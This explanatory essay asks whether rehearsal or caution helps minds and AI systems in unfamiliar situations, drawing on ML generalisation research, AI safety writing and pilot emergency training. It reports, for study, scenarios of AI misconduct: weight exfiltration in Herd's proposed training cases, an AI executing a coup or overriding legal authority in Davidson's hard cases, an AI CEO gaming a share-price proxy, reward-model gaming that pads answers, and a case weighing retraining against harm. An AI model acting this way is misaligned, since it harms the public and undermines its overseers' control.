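# Does planning in advance help minds cope with unfamiliar situations, and what does that show about AI systems?

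## What it means to plan for a situation unlike any before

Planning in advance means settling part of one's behaviour before the situation that calls for it arises. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, families agree where to meet if the house catches fire, and some AI agents train on experience generated by a computer model of their surroundings. Such preparation can clearly help when events go as expected, but it is harder to say whether it helps when they don't. The question has become practical for AI because developers may want to prepare their systems for transformative change, which nobody can rehearse in detail. Transformative change here means change driven by advanced AI that is large enough to alter the institutions, options and concepts that present decisions rely on.

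In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) gave an early account of why preparation should help, proposing that thought works like an engineer's scale model. The designers of the liner Queen Mary tried out their ideas on a model in a tank because models cost less than ships. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could likewise try out alternatives in its head, "react to future situations before they arise" and meet emergencies more safely. Such a model is now called a world model, meaning whatever a mind or system uses to predict what follows from an action. Craik cautioned that a working model differs from the thing it imitates, so it is bound to break down somewhere. An unfamiliar situation is a likely place for that to happen.

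### In and out of distribution

Machine learning has the most exact vocabulary for unfamiliarity. A distribution assigns a probability to every case that might occur. A system learns from cases drawn from a distribution *p* and later meets cases drawn from a distribution *q*. In the simplest tests, *p* and *q* are the same because researchers shuffle their data, train the system on one part and test it on the rest. When *p* and *q* differ, researchers call the difference a distribution shift and the later cases out-of-distribution, or OOD.

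The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses that definition and divides shifts by what has changed. Here *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is the right answer, such as "fork". Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so *p*(*x*) ≠ *q*(*x*), but the right answer for any given input stays the same, so *p*(*y*|*x*) = *q*(*y*|*x*). Under semantic shift, the relation between input and answer changes too, so a learner that remembers its training data perfectly can still be wrong.

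Taken literally, "*p* differs from *q*" is too broad a definition, since it counts someone who has driven mostly on weekdays and now drives on a Sunday as having met a distribution shift. *Contextures* (2025), a work on how AI models learn to represent data, separates subpopulation shift, in which familiar cases appear in new proportions, from shifts in which *q* contains cases that have zero probability under *p*. That distinction can also be hard to draw. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares deciding what counts as OOD to the Sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. Its benchmark grades test images by how far they have shifted instead of sorting them into two bins.

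This problem is worse with language models, because their training corpora are so large that hardly anyone can say what they left out. The experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoid it by using a small model trained only on clean, machine-written stories. The model then receives stories with typos in a chosen share of the words, and changing that share controls how far the stories differ from its training data.

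A situation can also look new to a person without being new to a model. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models to predict the formation energies of crystals, then tested them on materials that a chemist would call new, such as all compounds of an element omitted from the training data. They ran more than 700 such tests, and the models did well on most. One neural network scored above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, for 85% of the omitted elements in one large database. Li and colleagues mapped the data and found that the models did well because most of the "new" materials lay in regions that the training data already covered well. The models did fail on a few elements, chiefly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. On the hard tests, more data or longer training helped little and sometimes hurt.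 Crystals are very different from emergencies, but the result is a reason not to call a test out-of-distribution just because it looks strange to a person.

How unfamiliar data is does not by itself predict whether a system will fail on it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) found, in experiments with radar images, that how strongly an algorithm flagged a dataset as outlying was a poor guide to whether the classifier could still classify it. A claim that something is out-of-distribution is therefore incomplete unless it states how far, in what respect and for which learner.

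### Forks, and four kinds of novelty

Seth Herd, who worked for about two decades in a lab that trained neural networks as models of brain function, makes the same complaint in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. Herd compares the training data of a network that learns to recognise forks to an island. If the network has seen forks with three tines and with five, a fork with four is a lake, because training data surround it but none sit right beside it. If it has seen forks with three to five tines, a fork with two or six is a bay, because it is familiar in material, shape and lighting but outside the known range in one important respect. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far out to sea. Herd places a chatbot that ends up running the world roughly as far out, and proposes broader training as part of the remedy.

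The wooden fork is hard for several reasons, and preparation might deal with only some of them.

A situation unlike any before may be a new combination of familiar features. For example, a neural network trained on wooden spoons and two-tined metal forks might be shown a two-tined wooden fork. Handling such combinations correctly is called compositional generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, notes that people recombine familiar concepts easily, while the neural models of that time often failed to, even when they scored at human level on test data split at random from the same dataset as their training data.

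A new situation may lie beyond the range of known ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines this geometrically, treating each training example as a point and drawing a region that contains every weighted average of those points. If the examples have three to five tines, a case with four falls inside the region and a case with two falls outside. Predicting inside the region is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. When examples vary in many respects at once, almost any new case falls outside the region, even if it comes from the same distribution as the examples. Extrapolation in this sense is therefore routine, and it matters when the case is extreme in a respect that affects the answer.

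An unfamiliar situation may have a feature that the learner cannot represent, which is a more serious problem than a lack of examples. Li and colleagues point out that some systems encode each chemical element as a separate label. Such a system cannot generalise to a new element even in principle, because nothing in its encoding relates that element to the ones it knows. Systems that describe elements by properties such as electronegativity can relate a new element to similar ones.

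Finally, the change may be in the agent itself. Unlike a fork recogniser, an agent acts, and its actions help determine which situations it meets next. An agent's policy is the rule, learned or given, that picks its action in each situation. Strictly, then, *q* depends on the policy and can change even when the world does not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes how this happens in language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted approval. The stronger this push, the more the language model produces answers unlike any that people compared. If raters tended to favour detailed answers, the second model may have learned to associate length with approval, in which case the language model learns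 to pad its answers.

Psychologists study much the same problem under the name of transfer, the effect of practice in one situation on performance in another. Transfer between similar situations is called near, and transfer between very different ones is called far. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) give the example of a mechanic who repairs a new car with a familiar engine design as near transfer, and a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics as far transfer. Transfer can also be negative, as when people mistakenly use the word order of their first language in a second.

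Perkins and Salomon concede that near and far have no strict measure, and one of their examples shows the difficulty. Psychologists have disguised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, as a story about monsters who pass globes to one another under equivalent rules. The two versions are near in structure but far on the surface. People who have worked on one usually fail to recognise it in the other, but they make good use of what they learned once somebody points out the connection. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which tests of transfer can vary and rejects any single figure for the size of far transfer as misguided, which is Herd's objection applied to people.

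### Preparing beforehand and working it out on arrival

"Planning in advance" covers at least three activities. The simplest is deciding how to respond to a foreseen cue, such as taking the back stairs if the alarm sounds. The person does the thinking once and afterwards only has to recognise the cue. This kind of plan is quick to use but narrow. It doesn't help if the cue never appears, and following it may be harmful if the back stairs are on fire.

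Practice in a simulated situation, such as a fire drill or a session in a cockpit simulator, builds a skill and not just a rule. One way skills carry over to a new situation is what Perkins and Salomon call the "low road", in which features of the situation trigger well-practised responses. When someone rents a small truck for the first time, for example, the steering wheel and gear shift trigger the habits of driving a car. Their "high road" is a deliberate search for a principle that fits both the old situation and the new one, which takes time and effort but can connect situations that are much less alike. Rehearsal is the usual word for practising or imagining a response to a situation before it occurs, so it includes both drills and plans that a person runs through in the mind.

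A mind can also use imagined experience to improve its general policy, without preparing for a particular emergency. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a precise version of this called background planning. Besides its policy, the agent usually has a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The agent uses its world model to predict where an action would lead and how much reward it would bring, then adjusts its value function and policy as if the step had really happened. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines background planning by its timing, as improvement with a model while the agent is not interacting with the real environment.

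The alternative to all of these is decision-time planning, in which an agent waits until a choice arises and then uses its world model to pick an action. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat it and background planning as rival uses of the same learned model and ask when each does better. People seem to use both. In a review published in February 2026, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues cite evidence that mental simulation occurs at the moment of choice, when a reward arrives and during rest between trials. They also describe a trade-off between choosing by simulation, which is slow and takes a lot of computation but can find good actions in new situations, and choosing by habit, which is fast but needs past experience. Simulation's advantage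 in new situations depends on its being roughly right about them.

### Three travellers and a closed bridge

Ada, Ben and Cleo live on one bank of a river and work on the other. Each normally drives ten minutes to the Middle Bridge and ten minutes from there to the office. From the Middle Bridge, the detour over the North Bridge takes 25 minutes (12 to reach that bridge and 13 beyond it), and the detour over the South Bridge takes 30 (14 and 16). Ada has decided in advance to go north if the Middle Bridge closes. Ben has no plan, but he knows the roads and can work out a route in five minutes. Cleo has spent her evenings imagining journeys on a map where bridges never close.

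| Minutes to the office | Middle Bridge closed | Middle and North closed, with a notice at the first barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, who follows her plan | 35 | 69 |
| Ben, who works it out there | 40 | 45 |
| Cleo, whose bridges never close | 35, plus the time to correct her map | 40, plus the time to correct her map |

On the day Ada planned for, her plan saves her the five minutes that Ben spends thinking. Those five minutes would matter much more to a pilot than to a commuter. If she had also driven the detour beforehand, she would know which turn is easy to miss, and the practice would help her on any trip through those streets.

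When the North Bridge is closed as well, Ada drives 12 minutes to a second barrier, stops for five minutes to think, and still has 42 minutes to go. She could have imagined either closure, and only the combination was new. But the plan delays her only because she follows it without reading the notice. Without the notice, Ben would drive north too and reach the office five minutes after her. Working things out on arrival is better than planning ahead when the traveller finds information there that the planner did not have, and stops to use it.

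Cleo has a different problem. Her world model has no way to mark a bridge as closed, so every journey to the office she imagines crosses the Middle Bridge. Thinking harder at the barrier doesn't help while she uses the same model. But what she learned in the evenings can still be useful. Suppose her value function holds the minutes remaining from each bridge: 10 from Middle, 13 from North and 16 from South. When only the Middle Bridge closes, only the 10 is wrong. Once she can rule out that bridge, she can find the best detour by adding the time it takes to reach each of the others. North takes 12 + 13 = 25 minutes, and South takes 14 + 16 = 30. A false assumption in a world model spoils the estimates that depend on it, but the others remain usable if the model can be corrected.

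The case for preparing AI systems in advance often rests on an analogy with travellers like these. The argument is that preparation helps humans and animals in new situations, and AI systems resemble humans and animals in the relevant respects, so preparation will help AI systems in new situations too. Each of these terms needs to be defined. "Preparation" might mean Ada's rule, a practice drive or Cleo's evenings with the map, and evidence that one of these helps is not evidence that the others do. "New" might mean an unforeseen pair of closures or a map with no mark for them. "Help" might mean that a system can still achieve its aims or that it still has the right aims, since a driver who is excellent at finding detours can still be heading to the wrong place. Nobody can identify the "relevant respects" without knowing how preparation works in the humans and animals it helps.

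## Three views of what advance planning can do

Writers on AI safety disagree about how far preparation can help an AI system in situations nobody has encountered. Some think that rehearsal widens the range of situations a mind can handle, so developers should rehearse their systems on the decisions that matter most. Others think that rehearsal helps only where the world model is already roughly right and creates false confidence elsewhere, so they would rather have systems notice novelty and act cautiously. A third group accepts that rehearsal may work in humans but doubts that this shows much about AI systems, which may differ from humans in the respects that matter. Few writers hold only one of these views. Herd, for example, proposes the most direct form of rehearsal but also gives a good reason to distrust it.

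### The case for rehearsal

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems' goals and behaviour match what people intend, and much of it relies on lessons from small tasks extending to large ones. Developers reward a chatbot for being helpful and harmless when it drafts emails or fixes code, and hope that it will also decline to seize power if it ever gets the chance. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Herd proposes training systems on the large decisions directly, before they face any. Software would generate many versions of scenarios like these:

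- A user asks the model to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a place outside the developer's control. The user argues convincingly that leaving them where they are risks a disaster.
- A strong argument leads to the conclusion that the model's real goal is something other than being a helpful assistant, and the model has to decide which goal to pursue.
- The model realises that it could influence people so that the world runs in ways almost everyone would like better, and has to decide whether to do so.

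Herd would use adversarial scenarios that target the model's weak points. The training would resemble constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having an AI judge answers against written principles. Developers would also vary details that should not matter, such as the setting, the length of the conversation and how much the model may reason before it answers, so that the model's decision does not depend on them. Herd's precedent is CAD2RL, a 2016 experiment in which a system learned to fly in simulation. Varying the simulated wall textures, lighting and furniture greatly improved its flying in real buildings.

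The scenarios would make up only a small share of training, since most of it would still go to the jobs that the developer expects the model to do. Herd thinks they could still help, because each gives the model another way to understand what a principle means. But developers must first decide what the right answers are. For example, they would have to decide what an otherwise flawless model should conclude if it noticed one day that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings it could be helpful and harmless to.

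A capable system might also reason its way out of a rehearsed answer. Herd imagines developers who train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason superbly. As a last step, they train it to conclude, whenever it considers its goals, that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Herd expects such a strong reasoner to decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. Real training is less extreme, but it also mixes aims that can conflict, such as following instructions, keeping users engaged and solving hard problems. If most of a system's training favors one goal, a rehearsed conclusion that it has a conflicting goal amounts to a lie, which the system may discover. If the arguments are evenly balanced, the rehearsal could legitimately break the tie. These cases are hard to tell apart because, as Herd admits, nobody seems to know what it means for a complex system to have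 a "true goal".

The worry applies most to rehearsals that teach a verdict without reasons that would survive scrutiny. A system trained only on verdicts also has little to guide it in cases it didn't rehearse. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that extending a concept to new cases is a philosophical task and that AI systems will have to do a lot of it. For example, philosophers might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, test the proposal on strange cases, and then revise either the proposal or their judgement of the cases until the two fit. The familiar cases are like training data, and the strange ones are out-of-distribution. An AI system that tries to be honest or harmless will need to extend the concepts of honesty and harmlessness in a similar way when it makes decisions that no human has faced.

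Carlsmith argues that the system needs both the ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do that kind rather than another. He expects the ability to arrive eventually with general intelligence and considers the disposition harder. Experiments cannot show which extension of an ethical concept is right, and there may be no single correct one. People asking whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, for example, may want the answer to come from their own way of extending their moral practices, even if no fact makes that way better than another. Teaching a system to reason like this would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

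Asking people for guidance would not always avoid the problem. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to judge, and an AI system that could predict people's reactions to everything it said would constantly face doubtful cases. It might lack the time or ability to explain a case to a human. It might also predict that people would say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so that choosing the wording could itself be manipulative.

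Among other remedies, Carlsmith suggests training systems on excellent examples of people extending a principle in the middle of a real situation, rather than on academic papers. The systems would still be rehearsing, but they would rehearse a method instead of specific scenarios. This resembles the deliberate search for a shared principle that Perkins and Salomon call the high road to transfer, and it could in theory help in more situations than any list of scenarios could cover. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their methods must be wrong. A developer would then have to choose between imposing one tradition on everybody and reproducing the disagreement in the system.

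Writing scenarios can be useful even before training, because it shows where the instructions conflict. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson 2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes a general who commands a corps of drones and robotic vehicles through an AI system. The general tells the system that foreign agents have compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the Capitol and the White House. A system that simply follows orders would carry out a coup. Telling it to obey the law as well doesn't solve the problem. In a second version, the general presents an authentic memorandum from the government's legal office concluding that the deployment is lawful. If the system judges the memorandum's reasoning unsound and refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate human authority.

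In another scenario, the US military is fully automated, but thousands of officers each command a part of it, so nobody can direct the whole force alone. An AI system then receives a lawful, verified order, given without bad intent, to connect everything to a single terminal. Anyone who later held or stole that terminal could stage a coup. Existing law doesn't forbid the order because lawmakers never had to imagine such a system. Davidson sets out nine hard cases, including a conflict between accepting retraining and preventing harm, and others in which the chain of command is slow, unclear or compromised, but offers no solutions. Rehearsing responses to cases like these would require agreement on the right answers, which doesn't yet exist.

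In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse respond to the suggestion that people could leave such questions to later, wiser AI systems. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI takes over research and speeds it up enormously, and they think this would likely produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To convey the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

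MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon search far faster. But other problems would arrive before the AI that could help with them. For example, someone might use moderately capable systems to take over a country. Treaties and new institutions take years to build, and better AI may not shorten that much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one country had superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), that country would have no reason to share.

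People and institutions do most of this preparation. For AI systems, MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to work out in advance what a system should do in unusual, high-stakes situations. Suppose a developer has told a system to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President gives an order that might be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide how confident the system must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. One objection is that competition will override developers' choices, because they will have to build whatever sells best. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) reply in *The importance of AI character* that competition may constrain developers only loosely, that some changes cost little and bring large benefits, and that early choices can shape later ones.

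The rehearsal view is weakest on challenges nobody can foresee, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. Most of the technologies of an intelligence explosion may be ones nobody has imagined yet, and conceptual advances are even harder to predict. In their compressed century, even someone who tried hard in 1925 would have failed to foresee many of the main challenges. They therefore put much of their hope in preparations that don't depend on a particular forecast, such as better forecasting tools and more competent officials. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for rehearsing specific scenarios.

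### The case for caution

Craik warned that a working model breaks down somewhere, and rehearsal inside the model can't show where. Another hundred evenings with the same map would only have made Cleo more confident in it. A practised answer can also discourage a person from looking around, as Ada's plan did when she drove off without reading the notice. People who hold the caution view worry that an AI system that has rehearsed a similar situation may likewise act at once, when an unrehearsed system might have stopped to ask.

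Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the fullest technical account of this position. Plaut considers a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three possibilities equally well. More intelligence doesn't help, because the information is missing. Developers could add vases to the training, but they could not add everything, and situations that were impossible when training ended will keep arising. Plaut thinks that broader training is probably beneficial but can never be complete, so systems also need a way to behave in situations it didn't cover.

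Constant human supervision would be too expensive and often too slow. Plaut therefore wants the agent to recognise when it is uncertain or out of distribution and ask a mentor for help. Until help arrives, it should do nothing or follow another policy that its designers know to be safe.

This idea has a mathematical version. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees eventually try every kind of behaviour, which works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut gives the example of an agent with two buttons, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell. By trial and error, the agent can learn which is which only after its choice is permanent. Plaut and colleagues considered an agent that can ask a mentor to demonstrate the right action. They assumed that lessons from one situation apply to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity falls. They proved that an algorithm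 exists that makes both *R*(*T*)/*T* and *Q*(*T*)/*T* approach zero as *T* grows, where *R*(*T*) is the total reward the agent loses over *T* steps compared with the mentor and *Q*(*T*) is the number of times it asks for help. In the long run, the agent does almost as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help, even though some mistakes are irreparable.

The proof also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every training level, an agent learned to collect the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall. Plaut and colleagues then let the agent hand control to a mentor whenever a detector flagged a situation as unfamiliar. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help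 at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that spent a long time on a level without finishing it had probably asked. This worked because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun, and it would help an agent much less if its first mistake were fatal.

Results with language models were more encouraging. In a 2025 experiment, Plaut and colleagues gave twelve models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers, and added a note to the instructions saying that they could quit. Average safety rose by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A longer note listed situations in which the model must quit, such as when it couldn't rule out bad consequences from its next action. With that note, safety rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't test a note that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so part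 of the gain may come from the reminder to be safe.

In these cases the agent's concepts still fit the world, since the coin is still a coin after it has moved. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems extend human values, is concerned with changes that break the concepts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls this "model splintering", which happens when the features or concepts underlying a model stop working in a new setting.

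In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains an AI chief executive to raise its share price. The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. But the shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them prestige and run their social media accounts brilliantly, as the AI had intended from the start. Share price and benefit to shareholders had always gone together, but now the share price is zero while the benefit may be large. The bears themselves are a harder problem because they are somewhat like pets, servants and people, and no existing moral category quite covers them. Armstrong expects most readers to want more information before they judge.

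Concepts that break down in new situations are a bigger problem for values than for factual beliefs. Chemists could drop phlogiston once it stopped explaining anything, but a system meant to prevent suffering can't drop suffering from its aims because a new kind of creature makes the word hard to apply. Thinking about such creatures beforehand should help somewhat, since Armstrong counts imagined situations as part of the human training distribution if people have even vague preferences about them. But *Beyond the human training distribution* also notes that a verdict on a new case may depend on which analogy comes to mind first. Rehearsals that always presented such creatures as pets could accidentally determine how the system judges them.

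Armstrong does not think caution is enough, because almost any plan of a superintelligence would have some side effect as odd as the teddy bears, and a system that stopped at each one would never act. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) calls the ability to extend values to new situations vital for alignment, which is close to Carlsmith's position.

### Caution also needs a plan

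An agent that meets something new can fall back on a safe action only if somebody has already decided which action is safe. Stopping, for example, is safe for a coffee robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The proofs about asking for help assume a trustworthy mentor. In Davidson's first case, the system's supervisor is the general planning the coup, who will tell the system to proceed if it asks for help. In the second version, deferring to the proper legal office would not help either, because that office has approved the deployment in a memorandum.

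Even an honest mentor may not understand the question. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* compares an advanced AI system that wants human feedback to a person asking a dog whether to move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before the park, but that doesn't help with the choice of country. Designers who rely on caution therefore have to decide in advance what the system should do when no competent and honest person can answer in time.

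Plaut's experiment with quitting supports the same view. The models became safer when they were told they could stop, and the gain was more than twice as large when they also had a list, written beforehand, of when they should. That list is the same kind of plan as Ada's, except that it covers when to stop instead of where to drive.

Defenders of caution can accept all this, because it may be much easier to decide in advance when to stop than what to do. One well-chosen fallback may work in thousands of situations that nobody has described. Carlsmith notes that it does not take subtle philosophy to recognise that the worst kinds of misbehaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, are undesirable. Developers can rule those out now with some confidence. Cases like the single terminal are harder, because refusing a lawful order and carrying it out are both risky, and delay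 may amount to a decision.

### The doubt about the analogy

Everything so far could hold for people but not for machines. A person who rehearses an emergency already has a lifetime of experience and fairly settled aims, and the drill adds a little to both. Developers have to give a language model much of its skill and its aims through the same training process, so a rehearsal might change things that a fire drill doesn't. On this view, studies of pilots or rats can suggest experiments on AI systems but can't replace them. Discouraging results might not carry over either. If drills helped people only with the emergencies they had practiced, AI systems might still gain more from far larger and more varied rehearsals. Being unlike humans is also not in itself a reason to expect failure. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that systems with alien motivations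 can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

### When preparation pays

Part of the dispute between rehearsal and caution comes down to a sum. Suppose that preparing for a scenario gains 10 units if the planner has foreseen it well and costs 5 if the planner has foreseen it badly, in both cases compared with not preparing. Let *p* be the chance of having foreseen it well. Preparation then pays on average when

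10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 1/3.

Preparation helps on average when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *p* is the chance that foresight is good, *G* is the gain when it is good, and *L* is the loss when it is bad. Here *p* covers only situations where preparation makes a difference, because the others add no gain or loss.

| Assumption | Gain if foreseen well | Cost if foreseen badly | Preparation pays when *p* is above |
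|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 1/3 (33%) |
| A wrong response does lasting harm | 10 | 100 | 10/11 (91%) |
| The agent notices the mismatch and drops the plan | 10 | 1 | 1/11 (9%) |

The commute gives a similar result. Ada's plan saves 5 minutes when only the Middle Bridge is closed and adds 24 when the North Bridge is closed too, so it saves time on average only if the Middle Bridge alone is closed on more than 24/29, or about 83%, of those days. If she stops to read the notice at the barrier, she does as well as Ben when both bridges are closed. Reading the notice helps her far more than a better forecast of bridge closures would.

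Rehearsal and caution therefore don't always conflict. An agent that notices when its plan no longer fits can reasonably prepare for unlikely scenarios, because it loses little when its predictions are wrong. The two conflict if rehearsal makes the agent less likely to notice, since each new drill then increases the loss from a wrong prediction. They also conflict when the alternative to rehearsal is a cautious policy that does fairly well everywhere. Suppose such a policy gains 4 units in every case, and an agent must choose between it and acting on its preparation. Preparation is then the better choice only if it gains more than 4 units on average, which in the starting case happens only when *p* is above 3/5.

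Nobody can quantify *p* for transformative change. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of the planner in 1925 suggests it is low for detailed scenarios, but it may be higher for broad features such as a disputed chain of command. Designers have more influence over the harm a bad forecast does, because they can make an agent's plans easy to abandon.

### What the disagreement turns on

The sum treats each scenario as either foreseen or not, but practice on one emergency might also help with another. Suppose pilots who have drilled only engine failures handle a jammed rudder better than pilots who have drilled nothing. Then *p* is the chance that the actual event is similar enough to a rehearsed one for the practice to help, which could be high even if every detailed forecast is wrong. If practice helps only with the drilled emergency, a list of scenarios like Herd's protects a system only against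 the scenarios on it. We therefore first need to find out whether rehearsal helps with situations that nobody rehearsed.

When a mind that planned ahead copes with something new, the planning may not be the reason. Ben had no plan, and he found his way because he knew the roads. A fair test would compare minds that have the same knowledge but differ in whether they used it to plan ahead. Such comparisons rarely occur naturally, because people who prepare for emergencies also tend to learn more about them. AI developers need the answer to decide whether to spend money on imagined practice or on broader data and a better world model.

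Values may not carry over to unfamiliar situations the way skills do. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but it went to the wrong place. Rehearsal that improves an agent's skills but not its goals could make the agent more dangerous. Success in cockpits or mazes does not show that a rehearsed commitment to honesty would hold. The alignment training of language models tests that more directly.

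It would still be uncertain whether findings from ordinary shifts apply to transformative change. A simulator drill changes what goes wrong with the aircraft but not what "aircraft", "crew" and "safe landing" mean. Transformative change might change the meaning of the equivalent words, as the teddy bears do. It might also give AI systems their first real chance to act against human wishes and succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations that offer this chance "dangerous inputs". Developers can imitate such situations, but a system's good behaviour in an imitation is evidence about how it would behave in a real one only if its behaviour does not depend on the difference between the two.

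## Emergency training: what pilots' rehearsals carry over to

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers, and researchers can use simulators to vary how closely a test resembles that practice. Aviation is therefore a good place to study whether drills help with unrehearsed emergencies. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published one of the most direct tests in 2013. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training. All 18 responded correctly to each one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

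*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes how pilots responded to a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilots did this correctly when they expected a stall, so they knew the remedy. When the emergencies surprised them, they responded more slowly and made more mistakes.

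The drills may still have helped in the unfamiliar versions. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of untrained pilots, who might have done much worse. They also removed the familiar circumstances and the warning that something was about to go wrong at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered. It does show that perfect performance in a drill is poor evidence of how the same person will handle the same problem in another form.

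Records of real emergencies support the same conclusion. *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016) describes research by McKinney and Davis (2003) on 173 mechanical malfunctions in US Air Force fighters. Panels of experienced pilots judged whether the crew could have practised the whole situation beforehand and whether the crew's response was effective. In the 83 cases where the crew could have practised everything, 68 responses (82%) were effective, and deliberate practice was associated with better decisions. In the other 90, the malfunction occurred in a wider situation that was new, and McKinney and Davis found no relationship between practice and decision quality. These partly new emergencies may also be harder, because they include multiple failures and damaged flight controls, but the lack of any visible benefit from practice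 is discouraging for the rehearsal view.

Real emergencies also often differ from the ones that get the most attention. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* reports that, in US safety records, more than 96% of take-offs abandoned at high speed had causes other than the engines, and that a burst tyre is about four times as likely as an engine failure. A review of pilot training for the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) concludes that nobody can train pilots for everything that could happen in a modern cockpit, and favours teaching skills that apply to many situations. Experiments can test whether such skills exist and what kind of practice builds them.

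### Recognising an emergency

Geven attributed the pilots' mistakes to ordinary drills leaving out a step. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure doesn't have to work out that an engine has failed. *Identifying Black Swans* (2009), a work on unexpected events in aviation, divides the response to such an event into noticing it, diagnosing it and acting on it. Predictable drills give pilots plenty of practice in acting but little in noticing or diagnosing. People also respond more slowly to less probable events, so rarity alone makes an emergency hard to notice quickly.

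*Understanding Pilot Response to Flight Safety Events Using Categorisation Theory* (2019) offers a reason why unusual forms of a familiar emergency are hard to recognise. People identify an event by its similarity to an ideal example or to cases they remember. If every stall a pilot remembers began in level flight, after an instructor announced it, a stall caused by a gust during a turn will look quite different, even though the physics and the remedy are the same. The disguised Tower of Hanoi puzzle hides a familiar structure in the same way.

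Startle and surprise can make recognition even harder. Startle is a fast, involuntary response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the response to a mismatch between what people expect and what they observe, and it forces them to revise their understanding of the situation. The absence of an expected event can cause surprise but not startle. Diarra and colleagues report that a startle reflex can begin within about 14 milliseconds and disrupt complex movements for up to ten seconds, and that it may impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. In a US database of aviation incident reports, they found 4,361 that mentioned surprise and 583 that mentioned startle.

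Researchers who study surprise use the word "frame" for the mental structure a person uses to understand what is going on, which information matters and what it means. When events no longer fit the frame, the person has to find another. This takes working memory, which stress also uses up. If no frame fits, a pilot may see the instrument readings as unrelated numbers, and this confusion adds to the stress.

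Investigators blamed predictable training for part of what happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable. Their report, which Gillen quotes, found that startle played a major role in the crew's loss of control and understanding. It criticised training exercises as repetitive and well known to crews, and said they did not "promote and test the capacity to react to the unexpected".

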